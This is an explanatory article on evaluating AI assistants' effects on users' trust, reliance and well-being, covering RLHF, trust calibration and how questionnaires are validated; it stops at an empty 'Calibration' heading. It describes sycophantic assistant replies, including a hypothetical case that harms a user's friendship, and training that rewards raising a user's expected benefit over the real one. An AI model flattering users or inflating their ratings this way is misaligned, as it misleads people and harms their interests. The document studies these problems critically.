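# Measuring trust, collaboration and user well-being in evaluations of AI assistants

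## What trust, collaboration and well-being mean in the evaluation of AI assistants

AI assistants are programs built on large language models that answer questions, draft text and carry out tasks in conversation with a user. Developers mostly judge them by testing whether the output is correct and asking people which answers they prefer. Relational measures cover how an assistant affects the user's trust, collaboration, dependence, relationships or well-being. The ideas behind these measures predate chatbots; engineering psychologists were already studying trust in automatic controllers in the 1980s. The OECD (2025) reports that by 2023 close to 90% of its member countries, which are mostly rich, collected data on life satisfaction in national household surveys. Applying such measures to assistants is newer and less settled, partly because people now bring them problems that have no established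 correct answer.

A hypothetical case shows the difficulty. Hanna has quarrelled with an old friend who pulled out of their holiday the day before they were due to leave. She describes the quarrel to an assistant and asks for a message that tells the friend how she feels. In a fluent, warm reply, the assistant agrees that the friend behaved badly, treats the cancellation as part of a pattern, and drafts a firm message. Hanna gives the answer five stars and sends the draft unchanged. A month later, she and her friend barely speak, and Hanna misses her.

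Whether the assistant did well depends on which of these things an evaluator measures:

| Term | Meaning | In Hanna's case |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | The output or finished work meets a stated standard | She asked for a clear message and got one |
| User satisfaction | How much the user says they liked an answer, a conversation or an assistant, usually straight afterwards | Five stars |
| Trust | Willingness to depend on the assistant when it could let the user down | She would bring it her next quarrel too |
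| Reliance | What the user does with the advice: follow it, check it or ignore it | She sent the draft as it stood |
| Appropriate reliance | Following the assistant when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong | She should probably have overruled it |
| Human-AI synergy | Person and assistant together do better than either does alone | Unknown: nobody saw the message she would have written herself |
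| Well-being | How a person's life is going, in mood, life satisfaction, functioning and relationships | Worse after a month, at least in one friendship |

Any of these can rise while another falls. If the assistant had asked what the friend might say in her own defence, Hanna might have given it two stars and then called her friend. A year of good answers about recipes and tax can raise Hanna's trust but make her reliance worse, because she stops checking. She can also rely on a draft she doesn't trust if she is in a hurry. A stronger model can improve the finished work while synergy disappears, because the model alone now does better than the person and model together.

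Collaboration is the most loosely defined of these terms. In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) use "collaborative" for working together on a task, such as writing and revising a report, and "directive" for handing over a whole task. Hanna's request was closer to directive. Synergy is a stricter concept than either, because establishing it requires separate scores for the person, the assistant and the pair.

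The reply was also sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with the user when the facts or her interests did not warrant it. The assistant had only Hanna's side of the story. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which calls for an opt-in assistant mode trained for long-term well-being, separates emotional support from endorsement. An assistant can acknowledge that Hanna is hurt without saying that her friend is to blame. Hanna would be emotionally dependent if she came to feel that she needed the assistant and was distressed without it. Heavy reliance is different, because an accountant may use a spreadsheet all day and feel no distress without it on holiday.

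### How training on human preferences works

One reason why assistants lean towards answers like Hanna's lies in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers that people prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out a recipe at OpenAI that later work treats as standard:

1. Hired contractors, about 40 of them, write good answers to prompts, and the developers train the language model to imitate these.
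2. The contractors then see several of the model's own answers to the same prompt and rank them. This stage used about 33,000 prompts.
3. The developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Its output is a single number for each answer.
4. The developers adjust the assistant so that its answers earn high numbers from the reward model. They can then collect new comparisons and go round again.

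Some developers skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly, but the raw material is the same. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual model of the comparisons, which bears the names of the statisticians Bradley and Terry. If answer A has reward $r_A$ and answer B has reward $r_B$, then

$$P(\text{a person prefers A to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

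If answers A and B have equal rewards, each is equally likely to be chosen. If A's reward is one point higher, it has about a 73% chance. Training the reward model means finding numbers that make the observed choices likely. The calculation uses only the prompt, the two answers and the choice, all of which are available at the time of reading. It includes nothing about what Hanna does next or about her friend.

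Training on human preferences works well for faults that a reader can see. Ouyang and colleagues trained models this way, and contractors preferred the largest model's outputs to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. When an answer should stick to a supplied text, the trained models made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). Anderson and colleagues accept immediate preference as a reasonable target for summarising, coding and retrieval.

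Advice about a quarrel is harder to rate, because its value depends mostly on what happens afterwards. Someone who rates the answer immediately can only predict the consequences, and the answer has just influenced that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) formally distinguishes the user's real benefit, which depends on what happens in the world, from the rating, which reflects the benefit the rater expects given their beliefs after the conversation. An assistant can therefore raise the rating by improving either the outcome or the rater's expectation of it, and training rewards both equally. Hanna may have given five stars because she hoped her friend would apologise.

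The people who compare answers in training are often contractors who will never act on the advice. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes their judgments as quick local comparisons, made without seeing how the advice performs when somebody follows it. Some effects also build up over many answers, none of them bad by itself. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking about ambiguous romantic signals and keeps hearing that the other person is probably just busy. Weeks of these replies can put off an honest look at the situation. Collecting outcomes would help, but they arrive late, many users never report them, and it is hard to tell which of fifty replies caused them.

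On-the-spot feedback still has some value as a forecast, because people foresee some consequences and a rater may well mark down advice that is plainly reckless. But the gap is widest for personal advice. As of November 2026, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, still describe real-time judgments of single responses as the dominant training signal. They also point to research in which sycophantic replies made people feel less responsible in a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship, which is roughly what happened to Hanna. They add that training is one of several causes of such effects.

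### Trust and trustworthiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry treats trust as an attitude, here the user's, and trustworthiness as a property, here the assistant's. It also draws a distinction that evaluators could use more. Trust is justified when it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when its object is trustworthy. Hanna's year of good answers about recipes and tax gave her some evidence, so her trust was not foolish, but it was badly grounded where quarrels were concerned. Trust usually has three parts (a person trusts something to do a particular job), and a questionnaire item that reads only "do you trust this assistant?" leaves out the job.

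Much of the vocabulary for trust and reliance comes from research on autopilots and factory controllers. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They treat reliance as behaviour, which depends on trust but also on factors such as workload, time pressure and the person's confidence in their own ability. For example, an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experimental evidence that the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how far people relied on AI systems but not how far they trusted them. An evaluation therefore can't reliably infer trust from a log of accepted suggestions, or reliance from a trust questionnaire.

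Lee and See use the term "calibration" for the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's real capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and it can lead to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust, where trust falls short of the capabilities, can lead to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. A higher trust score is therefore an improvement only if the assistant's capabilities justify it, and evaluators have to check the assistant's answers to find out, because surveying more users cannot settle the question.

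That check is hard to specify for personal advice. We can test whether an autopilot holds its course, but there may be no single right message to send after a quarrel. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* reports that for health questions, too, appropriate reliance is difficult to define and to score from behaviour.

Philosophers also dispute whether a program can be trustworthy. Many hold that trust is more than reliance, because a broken alarm clock disappoints its owner but does not betray them. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) discusses an argument by Simion and Kelp that artefacts have functions, that functions bring norms, and that an artefact can be trustworthy by fulfilling them, but expresses doubt that a tool can have commitments or obligations in the required sense. Evaluators can use a less demanding definition, on which an assistant is trustworthy for a job if it does that job competently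 and in the user's interest. Researchers who ask whether users feel betrayed need to be more careful about what they mean by trust.

### Momentary affect and well-being

Momentary affect is how a person feels at a given moment, such as just after a conversation, while well-being is how their life is going. Hanna felt better that evening but was worse off a month later. Anderson and colleagues describe the opposite pattern, such as an athlete who is in pain during training but proud of the result. They also note that people get used to improvements, so even a real lift in mood may not last.

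Philosophers have long disagreed about what well-being consists of, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry sorts their answers into three families. Hedonists hold that it depends on pleasure and pain, while desire theorists hold that it depends on whether people get what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship, are good for a person in their own right, and this family includes accounts of flourishing in Aristotle's tradition. Social scientists often use life satisfaction instead. Plant (2020) argues in *Life satisfaction and its discontents* that this is really a desire theory.

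The definition of well-being used in an evaluation affects its results. Suppose that Hanna stops missing her friend and reports that she is content. She has lost nothing according to a mood scale or a life-satisfaction question, but she has lost a friendship according to an objective list of what makes a life go well. Every well-being measure relies on some view of what well-being is, whether or not its users intend it. The OECD guidelines address this by separating three components: evaluation of one's life, affect at a particular time, and eudaimonia, the sense that what one does is worthwhile. They recommend measuring all three where possible, and they treat the three together as only one part of well-being, alongside health, income, safety and social connections.

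### Three kinds of evidence

Evidence about an assistant's effect on people concerns what the model does, what the user reports, or what happens to the user.

Evidence about the model is the easiest to gather. An evaluator collects replies and scores them, often with a model judge, which is a language model that marks another model's conversations against a rubric. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark built from public records of real conversations, scores replies against a design code for social AI. In a check that continued 90 of the conversations for three more exchanges with a simulated user, a violation in the opening reply predicted later violations. No real user took part in those added exchanges, so the finding is about the model, and the paper notes that effects on welfare and dependence need to be studied in real users over time.

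User reports include ratings, trust questionnaires and mood scales. Outcomes include whether Hanna sent the message, whether she regretted it, and whether the friends are speaking. The two overlap, because asking people is often the only way to learn how their month went. Whether an answer is evidence about an outcome depends more on the question's subject and timing than on its format. "Did you like this answer?", asked immediately, shows how the answer was received. Asking "How satisfied are you with your life?" before the conversation and again a month after it gives evidence about an outcome, provided that the questionnaire measures what its name claims. This property is called construct validity, and it needs tests of its own.

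Ibrahim and colleagues recommend writing out the supposed path from a model's behaviour to its effect on a person, and then measuring along it. Each step is an inference, and several common ones need proof:

- From model behaviour to an effect on users. Finding manipulative language in a reply does not establish that it changed anybody's decision. An experiment with people can establish that, and evaluators can afterwards use the behaviour as a cheap warning sign.
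- From satisfaction to benefit. This takes a follow-up after the user has acted on the advice.
- From reported trust to reliance, or back again. This takes observation of what the same people do, with advice that is sometimes wrong.
- From trust to trustworthiness. This takes an independent check of the assistant's answers.
- From a change in the user's life to the assistant as its cause. Hanna's friendship may have been failing for years.

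### Random assignment and effect size

Random assignment is the standard way to show that an assistant caused a change in its users. The researcher decides by chance, as with a coin toss, which participants use which assistant. If people choose for themselves, those who pick a companion chatbot may already be lonelier, and comparing them with everyone else mixes up the chatbot's effect with the reasons for choosing it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in ways that nobody thought to measure. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the assistant caused the difference, provided that people did not drop out of one group more than the other. The result holds for those participants as a group over that period and does not show how the assistant affected any one person.

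Researchers often measure the size of a difference with the effect size d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (roughly how far individual scores typically lie from their average). In a study whose results can illustrate this, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people for a simulated shop and randomly assigned half to an assistant trained on immediate feedback and half to one trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 as soon as they had decided whether to buy, and again after the buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements.

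The immediate ratings averaged 3.74 for the assistant trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained on outcomes. The standard deviation was about 1.0, so d was about 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero with a hundred people in each group. In the second rating, the averages were 2.65 for the assistant trained on immediate feedback and 3.71 for the one trained on outcomes. The standard deviation was about 1.34, so d was about 0.8. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.8 means that a random member of the higher-scoring group scores above a random member of the lower-scoring group about 71% of the time, compared with 50% when there is no difference.

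Researchers often call an effect size (d) of 0.2 small and 0.8 large, but these labels don't measure importance. The same difference in points yields a larger d among people whose scores are close together, so a d from a study of students may not apply to the general public. A small d for lost friendships, in a product with very many users, can matter more than a large d for a mood that fades within the hour. Researchers should therefore report the difference in the scale's own points alongside d, and state when they took the measurement.

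## Testing whether a questionnaire about AI relationships is valid

Suppose a trial finds a difference of d = 0.4 between two assistants on a questionnaire named "emotional bonding". This shows a difference in bonding only if the questionnaire measures bonding, rather than how much people enjoyed their last conversation or how readily they agree with statements in general. Psychologists have a fairly settled procedure for checking this, and it applies equally to trust questionnaires, well-being scales and scores from a model judge. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (Boateng, Neilands and colleagues, 2018) divides the procedure into nine steps, from writing a definition to testing whether scores relate to other things as they should. Evaluators of assistants also need to test whether scores change when the relationship changes.

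Two recent questionnaires, the Human-AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI) and the machine companionship scale, have gone through the early validation steps but few of the later ones.

### Defining the construct and writing items

Questionnaire developers start by writing down what the construct (the attribute they want to measure) includes and excludes. Boateng and colleagues warn against defining it so narrowly that the questionnaire misses part of the phenomenon, or so loosely that it picks up answers that have little to do with the phenomenon.

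*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) suggests that published dependence scales are too narrow. It surveyed 290 people aged 18 to 25 in the United States who used chatbots at least weekly, and 74 of them agreed that they were dependent on AI. Yet these 74 mostly disagreed with the items on the scales. Their median answer to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was 1 out of 5, the same as everyone else's. When participants described dependence in their own words, they wrote about turning to the chatbot constantly, saving effort, and handing over their learning and decisions.

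The scales could still be valid, since heavy reliance is different from emotional dependence and only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship. But it would be a mistake to call a scale for emotional dependence simply "AI dependence" and then report that young users are hardly dependent on AI.

Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, built HAABI from users' accounts. They define affective bonding as an emotional connection to a conversational AI that has become psychologically significant and not merely useful, and they take no position on whether such a bond is good for anyone. They interviewed 52 people who confided in an AI or saw it as a friend or partner, then turned their language into 51 statements. Banks (2025), in *Measuring Machine Companionship*, started from a definition in the research literature, which describes companionship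 as a coordinated connection between a person and a machine that the person values for its own sake, that unfolds over time and that feels positive. Banks and a second scholar wrote 54 items to cover the parts of this definition.

### Checking that users understand the items

Experts usually review the items first. Three reviewers helped Chen and colleagues cut their list to 49 items, and four helped Banks cut another list to 44. But experts can't tell how an ordinary user will read a statement, so Boateng and colleagues recommend having 5 to 15 people think aloud as they answer the draft, in two or three rounds. *Validation of the DigCompThExO questionnaire for assessing exercise therapists’ competences* describes four stages at which an answer can go wrong: understanding the item, recalling what is relevant, forming a judgment, and fitting it to the response options. An item such as "this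 AI understands me" has failed if two users both tick 4 but one is rating how well the AI interprets her questions and the other how kindly it replies.

After their survey in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, Hossain and Nawmi (2026) checked the scores by interviewing 14 students with high, middling and low scores and comparing each student's account of their own behaviour with their score. Interviewing only high scorers would not have shown why the others had disagreed with the survey's statements.

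Neither Chen and colleagues nor Banks reports think-aloud interviews. One HAABI item suggests why they would have been useful. A reviewer objected that "I feel that the AI genuinely cares about me" conflated the AI's sincerity with its caring behaviour. Chen and colleagues say they reworded the item, but their published English list has "I believe the AI genuinely cares about me". The Chinese version may be clearer.

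### Factor analysis

A 20-item questionnaire may measure one thing, four things or nothing coherent. Factor analysis starts from the correlations between every pair of items and looks for a few underlying dimensions, called factors, that could produce them. An item's loading is the strength of its link to a factor. For example, people who dread losing the AI's memory may also get upset when it misunderstands them. If these answers correlate more closely with each other than either does with answers about romance, the analysis will assign them to a separate factor.

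Developers run the factor analysis twice. In the exploratory round, any item may load on any factor, and developers drop items that load weakly or on several factors. This fits the scale to one group of people, including that group's quirks. In the confirmatory round, they fix the structure in advance and test how closely it reproduces the correlations between items in a different group's answers. Two common measures of fit are the CFI, where 1 is perfect, and the RMSEA, where 0 is perfect. Chen and colleagues accepted a CFI above 0.90 and an RMSEA below 0.08. Boateng and colleagues recommend ten respondents per item, or 200 to 300 in all.

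Chen and colleagues surveyed 673 Chinese users. For the factor analysis they kept only the 474 who called the AI a confidant, friend, romantic partner or family member, and split them at random into halves of 237. The first half gave 20 items on four factors:

- emotional realism, the sense that the connection and the AI's care are genuine
- separation anxiety
- emotional investment, such as confiding in the AI and comforting it
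- romantic intimacy

In the second half, the structure fitted acceptably (CFI 0.919, RMSEA 0.056), and a single-factor model fitted much worse (CFI 0.827). Correlations between the factors ranged from 0.57 to 0.81, so the factors overlap a good deal.

Splitting one survey in half guards against chance patterns, but it doesn't show whether the results hold in other populations, because both halves were recruited in the same country, in the same month and by the same method. Chen and colleagues also left the 199 people who saw the AI as a tool or assistant out of the factor analysis, so it is unknown whether the four factors exist among people who mainly use an assistant for work.

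Banks gave the 44 items to 467 English-speaking users and ended with 12 items on two factors. "Eudaimonic exchange" (seven items) covers a connection that is fulfilling and makes the user better, and "connective coordination" (five items) covers being together and caring for each other. In a fresh sample of 249, the CFI was 0.942, but the RMSEA was 0.098, too high to meet the standard Chen and colleagues used. The two factors correlated at 0.70 in the first sample and 0.77 in the second, but a two-factor model still fitted clearly better than a one-factor model.

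The dropped items arguably matter more than the fit, because without them the finished scale is narrower than the definition it started from. It kept none of the items about a relationship unfolding over time and only one about valuing the connection for its own sake.

A questionnaire's items can look sensible even when the dimensions they are meant to measure don't exist. *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Zierahn and colleagues examined two personality questionnaires that other researchers had adapted for language models. The items did well in a review of their content, but factor analysis did not recover the five expected traits.

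### Reliability and what it does to correlations

Internal consistency, one of the two parts of measurement reliability, is the degree to which the items in a scale correlate with one another. Developers generally report it as Cronbach's alpha, with 0.70 as the usual minimum. HAABI's alpha is 0.905 for the whole scale and between 0.76 and 0.82 for the four subscales. Banks reports a related coefficient, omega, of 0.93 and 0.92 for the two factors.

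Checking whether a scale is stable over time requires a retest, in which the same people answer again when nothing should have changed. A scale can be internally consistent but less stable. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version* (2026) reports an alpha, the measure of consistency, of 0.868 for a scale of dependence on language models, but a correlation of only 0.697 between two sittings, among only 55 people. Real change between the sittings may explain some of the shortfall. An evaluator who plans to measure people before and after a month with an assistant needs the retest figure, because alpha comes from a single sitting.

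Poor reliability also hides relationships, an effect called attenuation. If two measures have reliabilities $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{r_{xx} \times r_{yy}}$$

Suppose the true correlation between bonding and loneliness is 0.5, the bonding scale has a reliability of 0.9, and a short loneliness scale has a reliability of 0.6. The observed correlation will be about $0.5 \times \sqrt{0.54} = 0.37$. The share of variation the two measures have in common falls from 25% to about 13%, and a small study could easily miss the correlation.

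The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. That assumption is doubtful when the same person fills in both questionnaires in one sitting and one mood, and the correlation may come out too high. HAABI is vulnerable to this problem because Chen and colleagues removed all its reverse-scored items, where agreement would have meant less bonding, after those items formed a separate factor. Agreement now always raises the score, so people who tend to agree with any statement will look more bonded than they are.

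### Convergent and discriminant validity

A good scale correlates with other measures of the same or closely related things (convergent validity) and much less with measures of different things (discriminant validity). Developers should state the expected correlations in advance, because they could explain almost any pattern afterwards.

HAABI scores correlated at 0.54 with an existing measure of anxious attachment to AI and at −0.38 with avoidant attachment, both in the expected direction. They correlated at 0.44 with the share of conversations that were emotional but only 0.27 with daily time spent, which suggests the scale reflects the kind of use more than the amount.

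The correlation of 0.53 with "AI-related flourishing" deserves less weight. Chen and colleagues reworded a general flourishing scale so that its items were about the effects of interacting with the AI, such as whether it gives life meaning. Someone who feels bonded to an AI will probably agree with these items, however the rest of their life is going. The report also describes the flourishing and attachment items as running from 1 to 5, but gives averages of 5.83 for flourishing and 5.37 for anxious attachment. These correlations are provisional until that discrepancy is explained.

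Banks predicted that companionship would go with weaker practical motives for using the AI, because people value companionship for its own sake. The prediction failed. Connective coordination had a slight negative link with practical motives, but eudaimonic exchange had a strong positive one (a standardised regression coefficient of 0.78). Banks suggests that AI companionship comes in two kinds, one partly practical and one valued for itself, and the pattern partly recurred in the second sample. This may be right, since three quarters of the companions in the first sample were general-purpose chatbots. But Banks proposed the explanation after seeing the results, and it means that a high score on eudaimonic exchange can come from a useful assistant as well as from a companion.

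High scores on a relational measure might only reflect user satisfaction, and this is the alternative explanation most worth ruling out. Four of the seven eudaimonic exchange items come from the "feels positive" part of the definition, and one of those four is that the connection is satisfying. Neither Banks nor Chen and colleagues compared their scale with a plain satisfaction rating. Without that comparison, an evaluator can't tell whether an assistant that scores as more companionable is just better liked.

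Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, show how easily ratings of different constructs can overlap. After each of up to ten daily conversations with a voice agent, 24 students rated five constructs, including perceived memory and conversational quality, with two items each. Alpha across all ten items was 0.94, which is a problem because the items were supposed to measure five different things. A standard check divides correlations between items from different scales by correlations between items from the same scale. The ratio should stay below about 0.90, but for perceived memory and conversational quality it was 0.98. For changes from one session to the next, it fell to 0.75. The levels of the two ratings were therefore almost inseparable, though the ratings did not always change together.

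### Predicting behaviour and detecting change

Relational scales are most useful if they predict outcomes, such as who will be distressed when a model becomes unavailable or who will be seeing less of their friends in three months. All of HAABI's criterion evidence is cross-sectional, because Chen and colleagues collected the scores and everything they compared them with in one survey. Scores rose from 2.23 out of 5 among people who saw the AI as a tool or assistant to 3.59 among those who saw it as a confidant and 4.17 among those who saw it as a friend, partner or relative. But people chose their own group in that same survey, and calling an AI a friend is close to agreeing with several of the items.

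A better test is possible when a company retires a model. Chen and colleagues mention users who described grief when OpenAI withdrew a model in 2025. A researcher could give the separation anxiety items to users before an announced retirement, then record who stops using the service, who moves to a substitute and who is still upset a month later. The items would fail the test if low and high scorers reacted alike.

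Banks measured loneliness in the same sitting as the questionnaire, so this was not a conventional predictive test either. People with higher eudaimonic exchange scores were slightly less lonely in the first sample, but the second sample showed no link.

A scale can rank people well even if their scores barely change when their relationship with an assistant does, so sensitivity to change has to be tested separately from prediction. Researchers give the scale before and after an event that should alter the bond, such as the loss of the AI's memory, and also give it twice to people who had no such event. The scale fails if both groups' scores change equally or neither group's scores change. HAABI may have trouble detecting increases, because people who saw the AI as a friend, partner or relative already averaged 4.17 out of a maximum of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.39.

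Even a sensitive scale has a limit for any one person, since scores wobble when nothing has happened. The usual threshold for reliable change, at 95% confidence, is

$$1.96 \times SD \times \sqrt{2(1 - r)}$$

where $r$ is the reliability. As an illustration, a 0-to-100 scale with a standard deviation of 20 and a reliability of 0.85 gives about 21 points. If Hanna's score rises by 12, nobody should conclude that she has become more attached. Using the Turkish scale's two reliabilities with the same standard deviation, the threshold is about 20 points with alpha and about 31 with the retest correlation, so the choice of figure matters.

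Group averages are far more precise than individual scores because random errors largely cancel out. With 200 people in each of two groups and the same standard deviation, a difference of 4 points between the averages is larger than chance would usually produce. A scale can therefore be precise enough to compare two assistants but too imprecise to use for warning individual users.

### Measurement invariance

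That comparison of assistants depends on measurement invariance, the property that the same score means the same thing across groups, occasions or assistants. In factor analysis, a person's answer $x$ to an item is

$$x = \tau + \lambda\xi + \varepsilon$$

Here $\xi$ is the person's level on the construct, $\lambda$ is the item's loading, $\tau$ is the intercept (the expected answer when $\xi$ is zero) and $\varepsilon$ is error. Averages are comparable only if $\tau$ and $\lambda$ are the same for both assistants.

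People may read "it understands me" differently depending on the assistant's style. Agreement may mean that a terse assistant works out what the user wants from half a sentence, or that a warm one seems to sympathise. Researchers also differ, with Sumida and colleagues counting the phrase towards perceived memory and HAABI counting a similar item towards emotional realism. If a warm style raised answers to the HAABI item by 0.6 points without strengthening the bond, the emotional realism score, which averages five items, would rise by 0.12. With the reported standard deviation of 0.61, that gives a d of about 0.2. A trial could therefore report a small effect on bonding that came entirely from how people read one sentence.

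Researchers test invariance in stages, which *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025) sets out:

| Level | What must be the same | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | Only the general structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Relationships between constructs |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Averages |

At each stage, researchers add a constraint and measure how much the model's fit worsens. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) uses common limits of a 0.010 fall in the CFI and a 0.015 rise in the RMSEA.

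Some scales pass the test for scalar invariance. In *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026), the comparative fit index (CFI) fell by only 0.007 at the scalar stage between the English and Chinese versions. Hossain and Nawmi found scalar invariance across gender, between students whose parents had and had not been to university, and between science and other majors. However, a scale in *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) showed metric but not scalar invariance across English, German and Italian, so average scores in the three languages can't safely be compared.

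Tests of measurement invariance across AI systems are rarer. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) compared perceived threats across application domains. Full scalar invariance failed, but partial invariance held after the researchers let one item's intercept vary. This is a reasonable remedy when most items are invariant.

Chen and colleagues report that users of companion and role-play apps scored higher on HAABI than users of general-purpose assistants (d = 0.48), and that men scored higher than women on emotional realism (d = 0.33). These differences may be real, but without an invariance test, researchers can't distinguish them from differences in how people read the items. The same problem arises when a developer updates the assistant halfway through a study. The test also needs large groups. Hossain and Nawmi had more than 125 people in every group, and a trial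 with 40 per assistant has to rely on evidence from a larger study of similar assistants.

### Accepting or rejecting a scale

HAABI and the machine companionship scale are both usable for exploratory research, and HAABI has the better-fitting structure. Neither is ready for use in deciding which of two assistants to release.

| Test | HAABI | Machine companionship scale |
|---|---|---|
| Structure in a second sample | Acceptable, in the other half of one survey | Mixed fit, in a fresh sample |
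| Retest | None reported | None reported |
| Separation from user satisfaction | Not tested | Not tested |
| Prediction of later behaviour | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sensitivity to change | Not tested | Not tested |
| Invariance across assistants | Not tested | No formal test |

An evaluator choosing a relational scale can apply these rules:

- Reject it if the developers give no written definition, or if the surviving items no longer cover that definition.
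- Try the items on 5 to 15 of the assistant's own users, thinking aloud, and reject the scale if they read key items in different ways.
- Reject it if the factor structure failed in a second sample, or if its scores are nearly interchangeable with satisfaction ratings.
- Accept it for comparing averages between assistants only with evidence of scalar or partial scalar invariance.
- Accept it for tracking individuals only with a retest and a reliable-change threshold small enough to be useful.
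- Accept it as evidence of later harm or benefit only if scores have predicted something that researchers observed afterwards.

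## Measuring trust through questionnaires and observed reliance

The most often used questionnaire for measuring trust in AI comes from Jian, Bisantz and Drury, who published it in 2000 for automated systems. Researchers adapt it by replacing "the system" with "the AI". People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the AI", and five express distrust.

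### Trust and distrust as separate scores

Jian and colleagues found correlations of about −0.95 between trust and distrust, and concluded that they were two ends of one scale. If so, an evaluator can reverse the distrust answers, average all 12 answers and report a single trust score. However, Spain and colleagues re-examined the questionnaire in 2008 and found two related but separate factors, according to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the field.

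*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested whether trust and distrust in AI are one factor or two. The researchers showed 1,485 people in the United States two short videos each, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, in which one system performed well and the other failed. The good chatbot knew that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, while the bad one answered that 50 is bigger than 5,000. A one-factor model fitted the ratings poorly (CFI 0.887, RMSEA 0.157). A two-factor model fitted better (CFI 0.952, RMSEA 0.103), but its RMSEA still exceeded the researchers' limit of 0.06. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, well short of a near-perfect −0.95. Positive feelings correlated more strongly with trust (0.41) than with distrust (−0.17).

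The second factor may simply reflect how the items are worded. All the distrust items are negatively worded, and people sometimes misread or skim such items, which can produce a separate factor. Wording may have caused a similar problem with the reverse-scored items that Chen and colleagues dropped from HAABI. Scharowski and colleagues accept that wording may have contributed, but they defend the split on theoretical grounds and recommend averaging the trust and distrust items separately, without reverse-scoring.

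The advice to score trust and distrust separately seems right, mainly because a single score hides too much. Suppose an experienced user trusts a chatbot's poems but has caught it inventing scientific references. She averages 5 on the trust items and 5.2 on the distrust items. A newcomer with no basis for either opinion averages 2 and 1. If the distrust answers are reversed and all 12 items are averaged, both people score 4.08. Separate scores have a drawback, though, because a habit of agreeing with every item partly cancels out in the combined score but raises both separate ones.

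The videos were also an easy test because they contrasted correct answers with nonsense. Trust in the chatbot averaged 4.57 for correct answers and 2.00 for nonsense, an effect size (d) of about 2. Two competent assistants will differ by far less, and trust ratings may not distinguish them.

### Two newer trust questionnaires

The Trust-In-LLMs Index has six items written specifically for large language models. In *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*, De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) started with eight items and tried them on respondents simulated by GPT-4 before surveying 1,000 people in the United States. The factor analysis uses responses from only the 521 people who had ever used a language model.

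De Duro and colleagues' questionnaire produced two factors, "closeness with LLMs" and "reliance on LLMs". The two-factor structure fitted a held-back part of the sample very well (CFI 0.995, RMSEA 0.046), but the factors correlated at 0.94, so an evaluator probably gains little by reporting both. Two of the three criteria the researchers used to choose the number of factors favoured a single factor. They kept two partly because earlier research on trust between colleagues distinguishes emotional trust from reasoned trust.

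The items raise more doubts than the statistics do. The closeness items cover dismay at being without language models, sharing worries about one's well-being, and spending time on improving prompts. Dismay is closer to emotional dependence than to trust, and improving prompts is mostly effort. The "reliance" items record opinions, but reliance here means behaviour. One of them reads "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine". A careful user who checks everything should agree, yet agreement raises the trust score. De Duro and colleagues suspect that people answered only the first half of the sentence. Asking a few real users to think aloud as they answered would probably have exposed the problem. Simulated respondents could not expose it, since GPT-4 seems to have processed the whole sentence. No one compared the scores with what respondents do when a model gives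 them bad advice.

The Trust in AI Scale separates functionality trust (is the system competent and useful?) from human-like trust (does it mean well, and is it honest?). This distinction could matter for personal advice, because a user might think that an assistant writes well and still doubt that it has their interests at heart. *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) used the scale with 403 adults in the United States. The scale's benevolence and integrity factors correlated at 0.966, so respondents barely distinguished between the two, and scoring them separately would give an evaluator little extra information.

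The broader distinction between human-like trust and functionality trust did reveal a difference. Liu and colleagues told some participants that an American company had developed their chatbot and told others that it was a Chinese company. Before the conversation started, the Chinese label lowered human-like trust but did not affect functionality trust. Both groups then talked to the same model, GPT-4o.

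### Calibration

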